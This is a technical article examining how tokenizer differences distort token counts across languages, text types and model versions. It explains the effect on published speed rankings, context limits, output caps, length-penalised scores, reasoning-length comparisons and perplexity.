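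A larger vocabulary allows more merges and therefore longer tokens. In the first example above, a fourth merge would add "sand". But the benefit for any one language depends on which languages the extra tokens serve. Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times as large as GPT-2's (262,145 tokens against 50,257), yet Gubler found that modern tokenizers improve on GPT-2 by less than 10 percent for English. On average, a language's sample used 16.8 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary and 5.3 percent of Gemma 3's. That is about 8,400 different tokens against 13,900, or only 1.6 times as many from the larger vocabulary.

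Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 164,000 tokens, and Moonshot AI gave much of it to Chinese. Gubler's Chinese sample used 42,000 different Kimi K2 tokens, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2. Across all the languages, Kimi K2 averaged 3.19 bytes per token, well below the 4.25 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But on program code, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 had almost equal bytes per token.

### Does the tokenizer or the kind of text matter more?

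In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text: essays, scientific papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables, random identifiers, the digits of pi and emoji. They took 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each kind. They measured the compression ratio, which is the number of characters divided by the number of tokens, so a higher ratio means fewer tokens for the same text.

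The highest and lowest ratios differed by about 100 percent for digits and emoji, and by roughly 20 to 50 percent for the other six kinds of text. For those six, a text of 1,000 tokens under the most efficient tokenizer would take 1,200 to 1,500 under the least efficient. The kind of text made an even larger difference. For most models, the ratio varied almost tenfold between emoji at one end and essays and code at the other. The ratio for essays was about 25 percent higher than for scientific papers.

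BPE gives frequent letter sequences their own tokens but not rare ones, so text made of common sequences takes fewer tokens. *SyntaxBench* isolates this effect by pairing English words with random strings of the same lengths. The English words averaged 3.17 characters per token and the random strings 1.89.

Some tokenizers split long prose into nearly the same number of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives average bytes per token for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 tokenizers. The averages were 3.77 and 3.85 on a sample of 16 historical books, and 4.18 and 4.37 on 16 scientific documents. The differences are 2 and 5 percent, although one vocabulary is almost twice the size of the other.

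The documents ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token. A 4,096-byte passage came to about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another. Lufkin and colleagues note that scanning errors, numerals and rare words produce shorter tokens than clean prose does. When converting between tokens and bytes for such documents, assuming an average document would therefore cause a larger error than using the wrong one of these two tokenizers.

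Serval counted the tokens in the same 1,997 English news sentences with seven current tokenizers. Six gave totals between 52,000 and 54,000, but the seventh, which several recent Claude models share, gave 84,000. The choice of tokenizer can therefore matter a great deal even for plain English if one of the models is a recent Claude. Roberts and colleagues found wider gaps than those among the six, probably in part because they compared the extremes of ten tokenizers, including some from less common model families.

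### Is a token three quarters of a word?

Roberts and colleagues also tested the common rule that one token is about 0.75 words. They used the 10,000 most frequent English words, in order of frequency. The Claude and Gemini tokenizers of the time averaged well above 0.75 words per token over the first 5,000 words and fell to about 0.75 only near the end of the list. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averaged closer to 0.6 over the whole list. For words picked at random from a large dictionary, the averages were between 0.35 and 0.45.

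Word lists make the rule look worse than it is for ordinary writing, because they count "the" once and running text repeats it constantly. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 11 tokenizers on whole sentences. English had 0.79 to 0.82 words per token, so the rule is only slightly off. It fails for French (0.58 to 0.77) and, badly, for Yoruba (0.32 to 0.59).

### The same content in different languages

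*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) traces research on these gaps to two studies from 2023. Petrov and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed differed between languages by a factor of 2 to 15. Ahia and colleagues found that the price of equivalent content varied about tenfold when users paid by the token.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps but not closed them. Serval divided the number of tokens in professional translations of the news sentences by the number in the English originals. The table shows some of the ratios. OpenAI's current tokenizer is o200k. Serval measured Claude only in French and Chinese.

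| Tokenizer | French | German | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tekken | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| o200k | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Claude | 1.45 | – | 1.15 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |

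Tekken has the lowest ratio for French and by far the highest for Khmer. The Chinese translation takes slightly fewer tokens than the English original with DeepSeek's tokenizer but 40 percent more with Tekken. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, likewise found that changing only the tokenizer can change the number of tokens in a text four- to sixfold within one language.

The French translation has 1.18 times as many characters as the English original, and Llama 3 uses 1.33 times as many tokens per character in French. Multiplied together, these factors give the French text 1.58 times as many tokens as the English (the factors shown are rounded). The character ratio is the same for every tokenizer, but Tekken uses only 1.11 times as many tokens per character in French.

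Counting tokens per word gives a smaller gap between French and English than counting tokens for the same content. For the five tokenizers that appear in both studies, the figures in *The African Language Tax* imply that French takes 1.14 to 1.38 times as many tokens per word as English. Serval's ratios for the same content are about 15 percent higher for all five. This difference could be explained by French translations using about 15 percent more words than the English originals.

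Two tokenizers can produce similar token counts for English text but very different counts for text in another language. Llama 4 and Qwen 3 use 1.23 and 1.25 tokens per English word, respectively. But *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) estimates that a 1,000-word Ukrainian court decision takes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4 and 3,902 with Qwen 3. A conversion factor measured on English text would miss nearly all of that difference.

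A tokenizer can have a low ratio to English and still produce a high token count, because its English count may itself be high. Claude's French ratio of 1.45 is lower than Llama 3's 1.58, but the French news sentences take 122,000 tokens with Claude and about 84,000 with Llama 3.

### New tokenizers under an old name

Developers sometimes change the tokenizer between versions of a model. Roberts and colleagues give the example "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing," which is 18 tokens long in Llama 1 and 2, 15 in Llama 3 and 16 in Llama 4. The same sentence is 15 tokens long in OpenAI's GPT-4 and 16 in GPT-5.

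In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that the new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same text takes about 30 percent more tokens in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Willison (2026) checked this in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* with four documents, three of them translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

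| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 ÷ Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| 4,279 lines of Python | 44,014 | 56,118 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

The English count rose by 42 percent, which is above the range Anthropic gave for Opus 4.7, while the Chinese count hardly changed. A single correction of 30 percent would be within about 3 percentage points for the Spanish and Python documents, but 12 points too low for the English one and 29 too high for the Chinese one. The English Declaration has about 1,750 words, so it averages 0.74 words per token with Sonnet 4.6, almost exactly the familiar rule, and 0.52 with Sonnet 5.

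The change also shows how ratios between languages can mislead. Spanish took 1.52 times as many tokens as English with Sonnet 4.6 and takes 1.42 times as many with Sonnet 5. The ratio fell only because the English token count grew even more than the Spanish count, which rose by 33 percent.

Claude's new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than most competitors' tokenizers do. *M-GATE* found an average of 3.1 English characters per token for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, against about 4.2 to 4.8 for other models. Across the 24 official languages of the European Union, *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 needed on average 50 percent more tokens than the median model, ranging from 11 percent more for Bulgarian to 92 percent more for German. Because the tokenizer is not public, the Claude counts come from Anthropic's counting service, which the company says gives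 estimates.

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 also thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels. If its answers take more tokens, the model may have written more text, the tokenizer may have split the same amount of text into more tokens, or both. The token count alone can't show which. The same problem affects published figures for context limits, speed and cost.

### One tokenizer, two counts

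Even with a single tokenizer, a text can have more than one token length. The merges leave the shorter tokens in the vocabulary, so several token sequences can spell the same word. With the first tokenizer in the example above, "hand" could be split as hand, h-and, h-an-d or h-a-n-d. The word "handstand" can be split in 12 ways, using from four to nine tokens.

Several token sequences can produce the same text, but the tokenizer always encodes that text as the same one, called the canonical tokenization. A model may generate a different one. For example, it may generate "h" and then "and", even though the tokenizer would encode "hand" as a single token. A researcher who saved only the text and tokenizes it again gets the canonical length, which may differ from the number of tokens the model generated.

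Chatzi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave models short texts from Wikipedia to translate, correct or rephrase, and ran each prompt 100 times, changing only the seed. Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Across the German tasks, the longest tokenization of an identical output had up to 15 percent more tokens than the shortest. The effect occurred in commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in open ones. For Turkish and Swahili, an OpenAI model produced identical outputs with different token counts on at least 7 percent of the prompts.

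These differences may not average out in a longer text. When GPT-4o mini generated a word with a non-canonical tokenization, it used the same tokens for all later occurrences in 88 percent of cases. Chatzi and colleagues also proved that, with BPE, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow. A long reply is therefore more likely to differ from its re-encoded version.

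For English, the effect on length is usually tiny. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded replies from four open models to text and encoded them again. The tasks were simple additions and GSM8K word problems with and without a chat template, with 2,048 replies for each model and task. Re-encoding changed 5.2 percent of the GSM8K replies from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was the highest rate. For the other three models, it changed no more than 0.4 percent on any task.

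Even in the worst combination, at most 0.08 percent of tokens were affected, or about one in a 1,200-token answer. Of 274 places where the sequences differed, re-encoding joined tokens in 201 and split them in 8, so a recount usually comes out slightly lower. In the other 65, only the boundary between tokens moved. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives an example of this, in which a model writes "having" as h-aving and the tokenizer re-encodes it as hav-ing. The count stays at two, but the model's input in the next turn changes.

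Chatzi and colleagues found higher rates of non-canonical outputs on school mathematics problems translated into German, 22 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Language is a likely reason for the difference between the two studies, since German words more often consist of several tokens, but the models and sampling settings may also have contributed.

Chat formatting adds tokens that are not part of the text. To measure this overhead for Claude, Serval sent the same text once, twice and three times in a single message. If the text takes $n$ tokens and the formatting takes $k$, one copy gives $n + k$ and two copies give $2n + k$. Doubling the first count and subtracting the second leaves $k$, which was 7 tokens for all seven texts Serval tried.

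Seven formatting tokens are negligible in a long document but not in a short message. Serval counted each of the 1,997 English news sentences as a separate message, so formatting added almost 14,000 tokens. Leaving them in would have raised the total of 84,000 by 17 percent. An earlier draft subtracted 8 tokens per message instead of 7, which made the English total about 2 percent too low.

Willison's table shows a similar effect. The token counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by 5 or 6 on every document, whether it has 3,000 tokens or 56,000. If their tokenizers split text differently, the gap should grow with the length of the document. The nearly constant gap suggests that the two models use the same tokenizer with different formatting around the message.

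Software that rebuilds a conversation can also change the text it sends. Dong and Qin added a turn to six test conversations and reapplied the chat template, and only two kept the same text. They also rewrote nine tool calls (the structured requests a model sends to other software) by reordering their fields or changing the spacing, and none kept the same text. The researchers constructed these cases, so they show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is.

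Two texts can also look identical but contain different characters. An é may be one character or an e followed by a separate accent mark, and a tokenizer can count the two forms differently. Serval converted every text to a single form before counting.

A new version of a tokenizer's files does not necessarily change the counts. Serval found that three versions of Mistral's Tekken gave identical counts on all 15 test texts. The versions differed only in their special tokens, such as those that mark the parts of a conversation. Faults in the surrounding software can affect the counts more than a change of version. *The African Language Tax* reports rerunning all of its Qwen 3 counts after the tokenizer's cache failed.

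## Which published figures change with the tokenizer?

Suppose one text consists of 9,000 characters of prose and another of 6,000 digits. A tokenizer that averages 4.5 characters per token on prose and puts three digits in each token splits each text into 2,000 tokens. A second tokenizer treats prose the same way but gives every digit its own token, so it splits the prose into 2,000 tokens and the digits into 6,000. Converting a token count from the first tokenizer to the second means multiplying by 1 for prose and by 3 for digits. For an answer that contains both, the factor is between 1 and 3 and depends on the mixture, which readers can't work out from a published token count.

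Which of two models writes longer answers, measured in tokens, can depend on the tokenizer. Suppose one model answers in 9,000 characters of prose, and another in 4,500 characters of prose and 1,500 digits. The all-prose answer is 2,000 tokens with either tokenizer, while the other is 1,500 tokens if digits are grouped in threes and 2,500 if each digit is its own token. Even when the same tokenizer is used for both models, the ranking depends on which one the tester picks.

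Comparisons within one model, on similar text, change least with the tokenizer. Suppose a new prompt shortens a model's average answer from 1,200 tokens to 900. With a tokenizer that produces 1.35 times as many tokens, the figures become 1,620 and 1,215, which is still a 25 percent reduction. The percentage would change only if the new prompt also changed the kind of text, for example by removing mostly digits.

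The share of answers above a fixed token length can change a lot with the tokenizer. Of three answers with 800, 900 and 1,200 tokens, one is longer than 1,000 tokens. If another tokenizer produces 35% more tokens for each answer, all three are. An average of several models' token counts, each made with the model's own tokenizer, mixes numbers in different units.

### A speed ranking that changed its unit

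Artificial Analysis measures how fast models generate text through different providers. It used to count every model's output with one reference tokenizer, OpenAI's o200k_base. On 3 November 2026, in version 3.0.0 of its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it switched to the native token counts that providers report.

The same release redefined speed. Artificial Analysis' older *LLM Performance Leaderboard* page defines it as the tokens received per second after the first chunk of the reply arrives. The new definition divides all output tokens, including reasoning tokens, by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

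Suppose a model takes 2 seconds to start and then writes 1,000 o200k_base tokens in 10 seconds. Its old speed, which excludes the wait, is 100 tokens per second, ignoring the few tokens in the first chunk. Including the wait lowers this to 83. If the model's own tokenizer counts 1.35 times as many tokens in the same text, the new published speed is 113, which is 13 percent higher than the old one although the user receives the same text at the same moment.

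Artificial Analysis changed several other things in that release. The headline speed had been the median for prompts of 10,000 tokens over 72 hours, and it became an average over five days of several workloads, including agent tasks with many turns. A request that fails on the provider's side now counts as a speed of zero. Speeds from before and after 3 November therefore aren't comparable, and no single factor would convert one set into the other. The company had already made a smaller break in the series on 2 March 2026, when it introduced new prompts and raised its default from 1,000 input tokens to 10,000.

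Cost estimates still require native token counts, because providers charge by the native token. Native counts also work for comparing several providers of one model, because the tokenizer is the same for all of them. They also give correct times when a calculation combines token counts with speeds. Artificial Analysis estimates the time a model needs per task by dividing its tokens per task by its tokens per second. If both numbers are in native tokens, the unit cancels and the result is in seconds.

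The older estimate of how long users wait for a reasoning model's answer was less consistent. It divided the average number of reasoning tokens by a speed measured in o200k_base tokens. When a model hides its reasoning, that average can only come from the provider's native count. Dividing it by an o200k_base speed gives the wrong time unless both tokenizers produce the same count. Where no average was available, the company assumed 2,000 reasoning tokens.

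The reference tokenizer was better, however, for comparing the speeds of different models. A model whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces now appears faster. If a recent Claude model and an OpenAI model took the same time to output Serval's English news sentences, Claude's speed would be nearly 60 percent higher when each model's speed is counted in its own tokens.

An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* described its reference tokenizer misleadingly. It called its unit "OpenAI tokens" and attributed it to the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but named o200k_base as the tokenizer it used. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's tokenizer library, lists cl100k_base for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and o200k_base for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

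The difference is small in English. In the guide's example, the same six short messages take 129 tokens for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o, including the chat formatting. A Japanese birthday greeting takes nine tokens with cl100k_base and eight with o200k_base. So the mistake barely affected the meaning of the speeds, but anyone who tried to reproduce them with the library's tokenizer for GPT-4 would have used the wrong one.

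Artificial Analysis also publishes an index of model ability, along with the cost of running its tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it uses the providers' token counts here too, and in the rare cases where a provider gives none, it uses a "canonical" tokenizer. The resulting counts are in a different unit from the providers' counts beside them, and if a model hides its reasoning, they can cover only the visible part of the reply.

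### Output caps and context limits

In the same tests, Artificial Analysis caps the output of non-reasoning models at 16,384 tokens, or less if the model can't write that much. If a new tokenizer yields 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the top of the range Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.7, the cap allows only as much text as about 12,100 tokens did under the old tokenizer. An answer that took 13,000 old tokens would now lose its ending, so the new model can score lower on that question even if it writes the same answer.

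The same token cap also allows different amounts of text for models from different developers. *M-GATE* found an average of 3.1 English characters per token for recent Claude models, so a cap of 16,384 tokens allows them about 51,000 characters. It found 4.2 to 4.8 characters per token for other models, which allows them 69,000 to 79,000.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the cap. A cap in native tokens is a sensible way to limit computation or cost, because a model does one round of computation for every token it writes. But it doesn't allow every model the same amount of text. The difference affects scores only when answers come close to the cap, which happens with long reasoning but not with most short answers. For reasoning models, Artificial Analysis uses the highest output limit each developer allows.

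A context limit, the largest number of input and output tokens a model can process together, is also measured in native tokens. At the tokens-per-word rates for the English Declaration of Human Rights, the same published limit of one million tokens would hold about 740,000 words with Claude Sonnet 4.6's tokenizer and 520,000 with Sonnet 5's.

Roberts and colleagues converted models' context limits to a common scale. They multiplied each model's limit by its average number of characters per token for a given kind of text, then divided by Llama 3's average for essays. Models with equal advertised limits held different amounts of text, and for almost every kind of text the converted limit was far below the advertised one.

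The second result looks worse than it is because it uses essay tokens as the common unit. Essays are among the kinds of text that take the fewest tokens per character, so the limits for most other kinds look small. The same limits would look larger if the unit were based on financial tables. The choice of unit doesn't affect the differences between models on the same kind of text, which are more useful for choosing a model.

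### What "128K" means in a long-context test

Long-context tests usually report a score for each prompt length, such as 32K or 128K tokens. In one of the best known, RULER, a model has to find, trace or count items hidden in a long text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks at six lengths from 4K to 128K. It defined a model's effective length as the longest at which the model still scored above a fixed threshold, the score of the small model Llama2-7B at 4K. All 17 models were advertised as handling at least 32K, but only half of them passed the threshold at that length.

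In RULER, the tester chooses a target length and a tokenizer, and the software builds prompts to fit (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). For question-answering tasks, it adjusts the number of irrelevant documents. The instructions for RULER's successor in NVIDIA's *Long-context* require the tester to name a tokenizer, and their example uses the tokenizer of the model under test. A ready-made 128K configuration from NVIDIA leaves the tokenizer field empty.

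"128K" can also mean different numbers of tokens. That configuration sets it to 128,000, while the example for RULER's successor uses 131,072, which is 2.4 percent more.

Each model's own tokenizer is the right one for checking its advertised limit, because the limit is counted in that tokenizer's tokens. But models tested at "128K" this way receive different amounts of text. Mai and Attia avoided this by counting the pieces between spaces, which are roughly words. Their 128K prompts are therefore considerably longer than most readers would expect. They contain about 170,000 tokens by the rule of three quarters of a word per token, and would contain about 246,000 at Claude Sonnet 5's rate.

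Counting by spaces gives every model the same text, but it works only for ordinary writing in languages that put spaces between words. A string of 6,000 digits would count as one token, and so would a Chinese sentence without spaces. Mai and Attia used English tasks, so counting by spaces probably did little harm.

They also used this count to select questions from OpenAI's MRCR, a test in which the model must find one of several similar replies in a long conversation, and kept only conversations of up to 128K. A tester who applied the same limit with a model's tokenizer would keep fewer of the long conversations. Two scores for "MRCR up to 128K" can therefore come from different sets of questions, and the set with shorter conversations is probably easier.

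Results that NVIDIA lists for RULER's successor give a rough idea of how much text length affects scores. When the length doubled from 131,072 to 262,144 tokens, GPT-4.1's score fell from 86.5 to 80.6 percent, and a large Qwen3 model's fell from 78.2 to 65.3 percent. If scores fall linearly with the logarithm of the length, 1.35 times as much text would cause 43 percent of the drop caused by a doubling, or about 2.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.6 for the Qwen3 model. A difference of this size could change the order of two models with similar scores, but not of two with very different scores.

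Effective length is more sensitive because it depends on a threshold. The tested lengths double each time, so a model that narrowly passes at 64K has an effective length of 64K, while one that narrowly fails at that length has 32K. A small difference in the amount of text can therefore halve the published figure.

A mismatch can also prevent other people from running a test. In GraphWalks, a model must follow connections in a large network whose points have random hexadecimal names. *Section 6*, a summary of capability results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that half of the problems in the 256K to 1M group exceed the one-million-token limit for public users. One possible reason is that the test's developers used a different tokenizer, since tokenizers differ on random strings. Another is that "1M" meant 1,048,576 tokens in the test and 1,000,000 in the limit.

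### Scores with a penalty for length

Graders often prefer longer answers, so some benchmarks adjust their scores for length. Artificial Analysis reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, but the table listing the score doesn't give the unit of length. The tokenizer has no effect on the adjustment if the unit is characters, but if it is native tokens, two models can lose different numbers of points for the same reply.

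A simple adjustment subtracts $\beta$ points for each token above some allowed length. A reply of $C$ characters has $C/c$ tokens with a tokenizer that averages $c$ characters per token. Two models that write this reply with tokenizers averaging $c_1$ and $c_2$ characters per token, both going over the allowed length, will have scores that differ by

$$\beta C \left(\frac{1}{c_1} - \frac{1}{c_2}\right)$$

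Suppose a scoring rule subtracts one point for every 100 tokens above 500, and two models write the same reply of 2,790 characters. If the first model's tokenizer averages 3.1 characters per token, its reply has 900 tokens and loses 4 points. If the second's averages 4.5, its reply has 620 tokens and loses 1.2 points. The tokenizers alone cause the 2.8-point difference.

A different $\beta$ could correct for a tokenizer that makes every model's replies 35 percent longer, but no single $\beta$ can correct for a factor that differs from model to model. Counting every visible reply with one reference tokenizer removes most of the problem, though replies with many digits could still gain or lose from the choice of tokenizer.

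### Comparing how long models reason

Developers and researchers often compare how many tokens models use to reach an answer, to estimate costs or see which model reasons more efficiently. Native token counts, together with the price per token, are the right measure of cost, but they can be quite misleading about the amount of reasoning. A chain of reasoning with 40,000 characters has about 12,900 tokens at 3.1 characters per token and 8,900 at 4.5. A table of native counts would show one model reasoning 45 percent longer than the other, although both wrote the same amount of text.

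Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer and tends to think more than Opus 4.6 at high effort, but Anthropic reports that token use improved at every effort level on its own coding evaluation. The same text can take 1.35 times as many tokens with the new tokenizer, so if both models used the same number of tokens, Opus 4.7 would have written up to 26 percent less text. Comparing token counts can therefore understate how much shorter the new model's output has become. The price per token did not change, so the user's bill still depends on the token count.

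Decoding settings can change output length by as much as the tokenizer does. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6, with output capped at 32K tokens. They used publicly available versions of Qwen3 reasoning models, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 2. The accuracies match the paper's MATH500 results.

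| Model (2-bit) | Temperature | Average length (tokens) | Replies that hit the cap | Replies with loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 10,248 | 26.2% | 28.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 7,325 | 13.2% | 18.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30,140 | 98.0% | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 28,814 | 93.4% | 90.2% | 17.2% |

With the same tokenizer, greedy decoding made the larger model's average reply 40 percent longer. This result comes from one run per setting, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of capped replies differed by 13 percentage points, which is about five standard errors with 500 problems. The difference in accuracy is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors.

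If the cap was 32,768 tokens, the replies that reached it contributed about 8,600 tokens to the greedy average of 10,248, and about 4,300 to the average of 7,325 at temperature 0.6. The replies that finished on their own then averaged about 2,300 tokens under greedy decoding and 3,500 at temperature 0.6. So finished replies were longer at the higher temperature, and the overall average was lower only because fewer replies reached the cap. Finished replies may have been longer because the model now solved, at length, some hard problems that had sent it into a loop under greedy decoding.

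The capped replies account for the whole difference, so its size depends on the cap. Alimaskina and colleagues also ran the larger model on GPQA-Diamond with caps of 4K, 8K and 32K. The compressed model's accuracy stayed nearly flat as the cap rose, but its reasoning became much longer. A study with a cap of 4K would have missed most of this growth.

These are extreme conditions. Compression to 2 bits makes models prone to loops, and an uncompressed model would probably react less to temperature. But a paper may publish a length without mentioning compression. In eight model-benchmark pairs where the 2-bit versions became unstable but remained partly useful, the average reasoning length rose from 1,792 tokens at 16 bits to 12,222 at 2 bits. The software that runs a model can also change the length of its replies, as the comparison of inference engines showed.

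Suppose a leaderboard reports an average of 7,300 tokens for one version of a model and 10,200 for the next, a ratio of 1.40, but doesn't report the sampling settings or the tokenizer. A new tokenizer could cause an increase of this size even if the text stayed the same, since Claude Sonnet 5 uses 1.42 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 for the English Declaration. Switching from temperature 0.6 to greedy decoding could also cause it, as it did for the compressed Qwen3-32B. Or the newer model might reason more.

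Readers need to know both the tokenizers and the settings to work out why two versions' token counts differ. If they know only the tokenizers, they can estimate how much text each version wrote, but can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the temperature, cap or effort setting. Knowing only the settings doesn't rule out a change in the tokenizer. Artificial Analysis publishes more of this information than most, including its counting method, its output caps and its temperatures (0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the developer recommends something else).

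### Reasoning that outsiders can't recount

Anyone who has the text of a reply can recount its tokens with a different tokenizer. But when a provider hides a model's reasoning, outsiders receive only the token count, so they can't convert it to a common unit or check whether it is correct.

By default, Anthropic returns Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning with the text left empty. A user can change the display setting so that text comes back, but a recount of the reasoning tokens would be valid only if that text were the complete reasoning and not a summary. Anthropic warns that the model may decline requests to write its reasoning out in the answer, under a category called "reasoning_extraction".

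Opus 5.5 also divides its output differently from Opus 5. Opus 5 returned its short notes between tool calls as ordinary text, but Opus 5.5 returns them as part of the reasoning, which is empty by default. A researcher who measures only visible text would therefore measure less output from Opus 5.5 during agent tasks, even if it writes the same notes. Counting all the output tokens would avoid this error, but those tokens are native and the researcher can't recount them.

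For many replies, most of the tokens are hidden. In the earlier example from OpenAI's guide, with 1,024 reasoning tokens, an outsider could recount at most 162. OpenAI's tokenizers are public, but outsiders don't have the hidden text to run them on. Recounting the visible text with another tokenizer and adding the 1,024 hidden tokens would mix two different units.

A researcher could instead measure a conversion factor on the visible answers and apply it to the reasoning. This works if both contain the same kind of text, which is doubtful when a model does calculations in its hidden reasoning and then explains the result in prose. With the two tokenizers from the start of this section, 1,024 hidden tokens under the three-digit tokenizer would remain 1,024 under the single-digit one if the reasoning were all prose, but would become 3,072 if it were all digits. The researcher can't tell from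 the visible answer where the true count falls in this range.

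## Do bytes or characters give a fair common unit?

The best unit depends on why length is being measured. Native tokens suit questions about cost, memory and computation, but not about how much text a model read or wrote. To measure the amount of text, a tester can count words, characters or bytes, which don't depend on a tokenizer, or run every text through one reference tokenizer. Words work only in languages that put spaces between them, so characters and bytes are the general candidates.

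### The same sentence in characters and in bytes

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. *MYTE* (2024) explains that basic Latin letters take one byte, Cyrillic letters two, and Indic and Chinese characters three or four. The English word "cat" has three characters and takes three bytes. The Hindi word, बिल्ली, has six Unicode characters and takes 18 bytes. The Chinese word, 猫, has one character and takes three bytes.

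*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) gives average sentence lengths for a set of translations into 204 languages, in UTF-8 and in a proposed encoding that stores three-byte characters in two bytes. The character counts below are calculated from its figures. The English row is calculated from *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025), which reports that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content.

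| Language | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 | Bytes in the proposed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 130 | about 130 | – |
| Chinese (simplified) | 43 | 119 | 81 |
| Nepali | 125 | 335 | 230 |
| Tamil | 152 | 417 | 284 |
| Burmese | 161 | 460 | 311 |

Neither bytes nor characters are neutral between languages. A limit of 1,000 bytes would hold nearly eight of the English sentences but only three of the Nepali ones, which use the same script as Hindi. A limit of 1,000 characters would treat English and Nepali almost equally but hold 23 of the Chinese sentences. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) points out that Chinese is close to English in bytes because it uses more bytes per character but fewer characters. In plain English text, the choice of unit hardly matters because nearly every character takes one byte.

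Roberts and colleagues counted Unicode characters because a byte count depends on the encoding. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, a large English training set, preferred bytes because what counts as one character in Unicode is ambiguous. Both objections are correct, but a tester can address the first by stating the encoding and the second by stating the counting rule.

A reference tokenizer, which Artificial Analysis used for its speed rankings until November 2026, gives lengths in a familiar unit. But it splits text that resembles its training data into fewer tokens, so a Chinese translation can be longer than its English original with one reference tokenizer and shorter with another, as Serval's counts showed. Roberts and colleagues call their choice of Llama 3 arbitrary. Characters seem better for comparing the length of visible answers in one language, since anyone can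 repeat the count without a particular tokenizer.

### Loss per token and perplexity

Some measures of how well a model predicts existing text divide by length, so the choice of unit affects the score. The tester gives the model a fixed text and records the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The model generates no text, so top-p, the seed and the output cap don't affect the score, but the tokenizer does.

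If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Loss per token is the average over the text. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, so a model with a loss of 4 bits per token has a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time.

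The two small tokenizers described earlier split "handstand" into four and eight tokens. Suppose two models, each using one of these tokenizers, both give the whole word a probability of 1 in 65,536, a loss of 16 bits. The loss per token is then 4 bits with four tokens and 2 bits with eight, so the perplexities are 16 and 4. The model with the shorter tokens looks far better, although both predicted the word equally well. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns users about this effect.

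Dividing every model's total loss by the same token count can change how the models rank. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that Mixtral's tokenizer splits into 328,704 tokens and Llama 3's into 288,768. When they used Llama 3's count for every model, the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rose from 4.10 to 4.99 and that of Gemma 3 27B rose from 4.74 to 4.90, which left Gemma with the lower perplexity of the two.

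### Bits per byte

Bits per byte divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which no tokenizer can change. It is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total bits}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{total bits}}{\text{tokens}}$$

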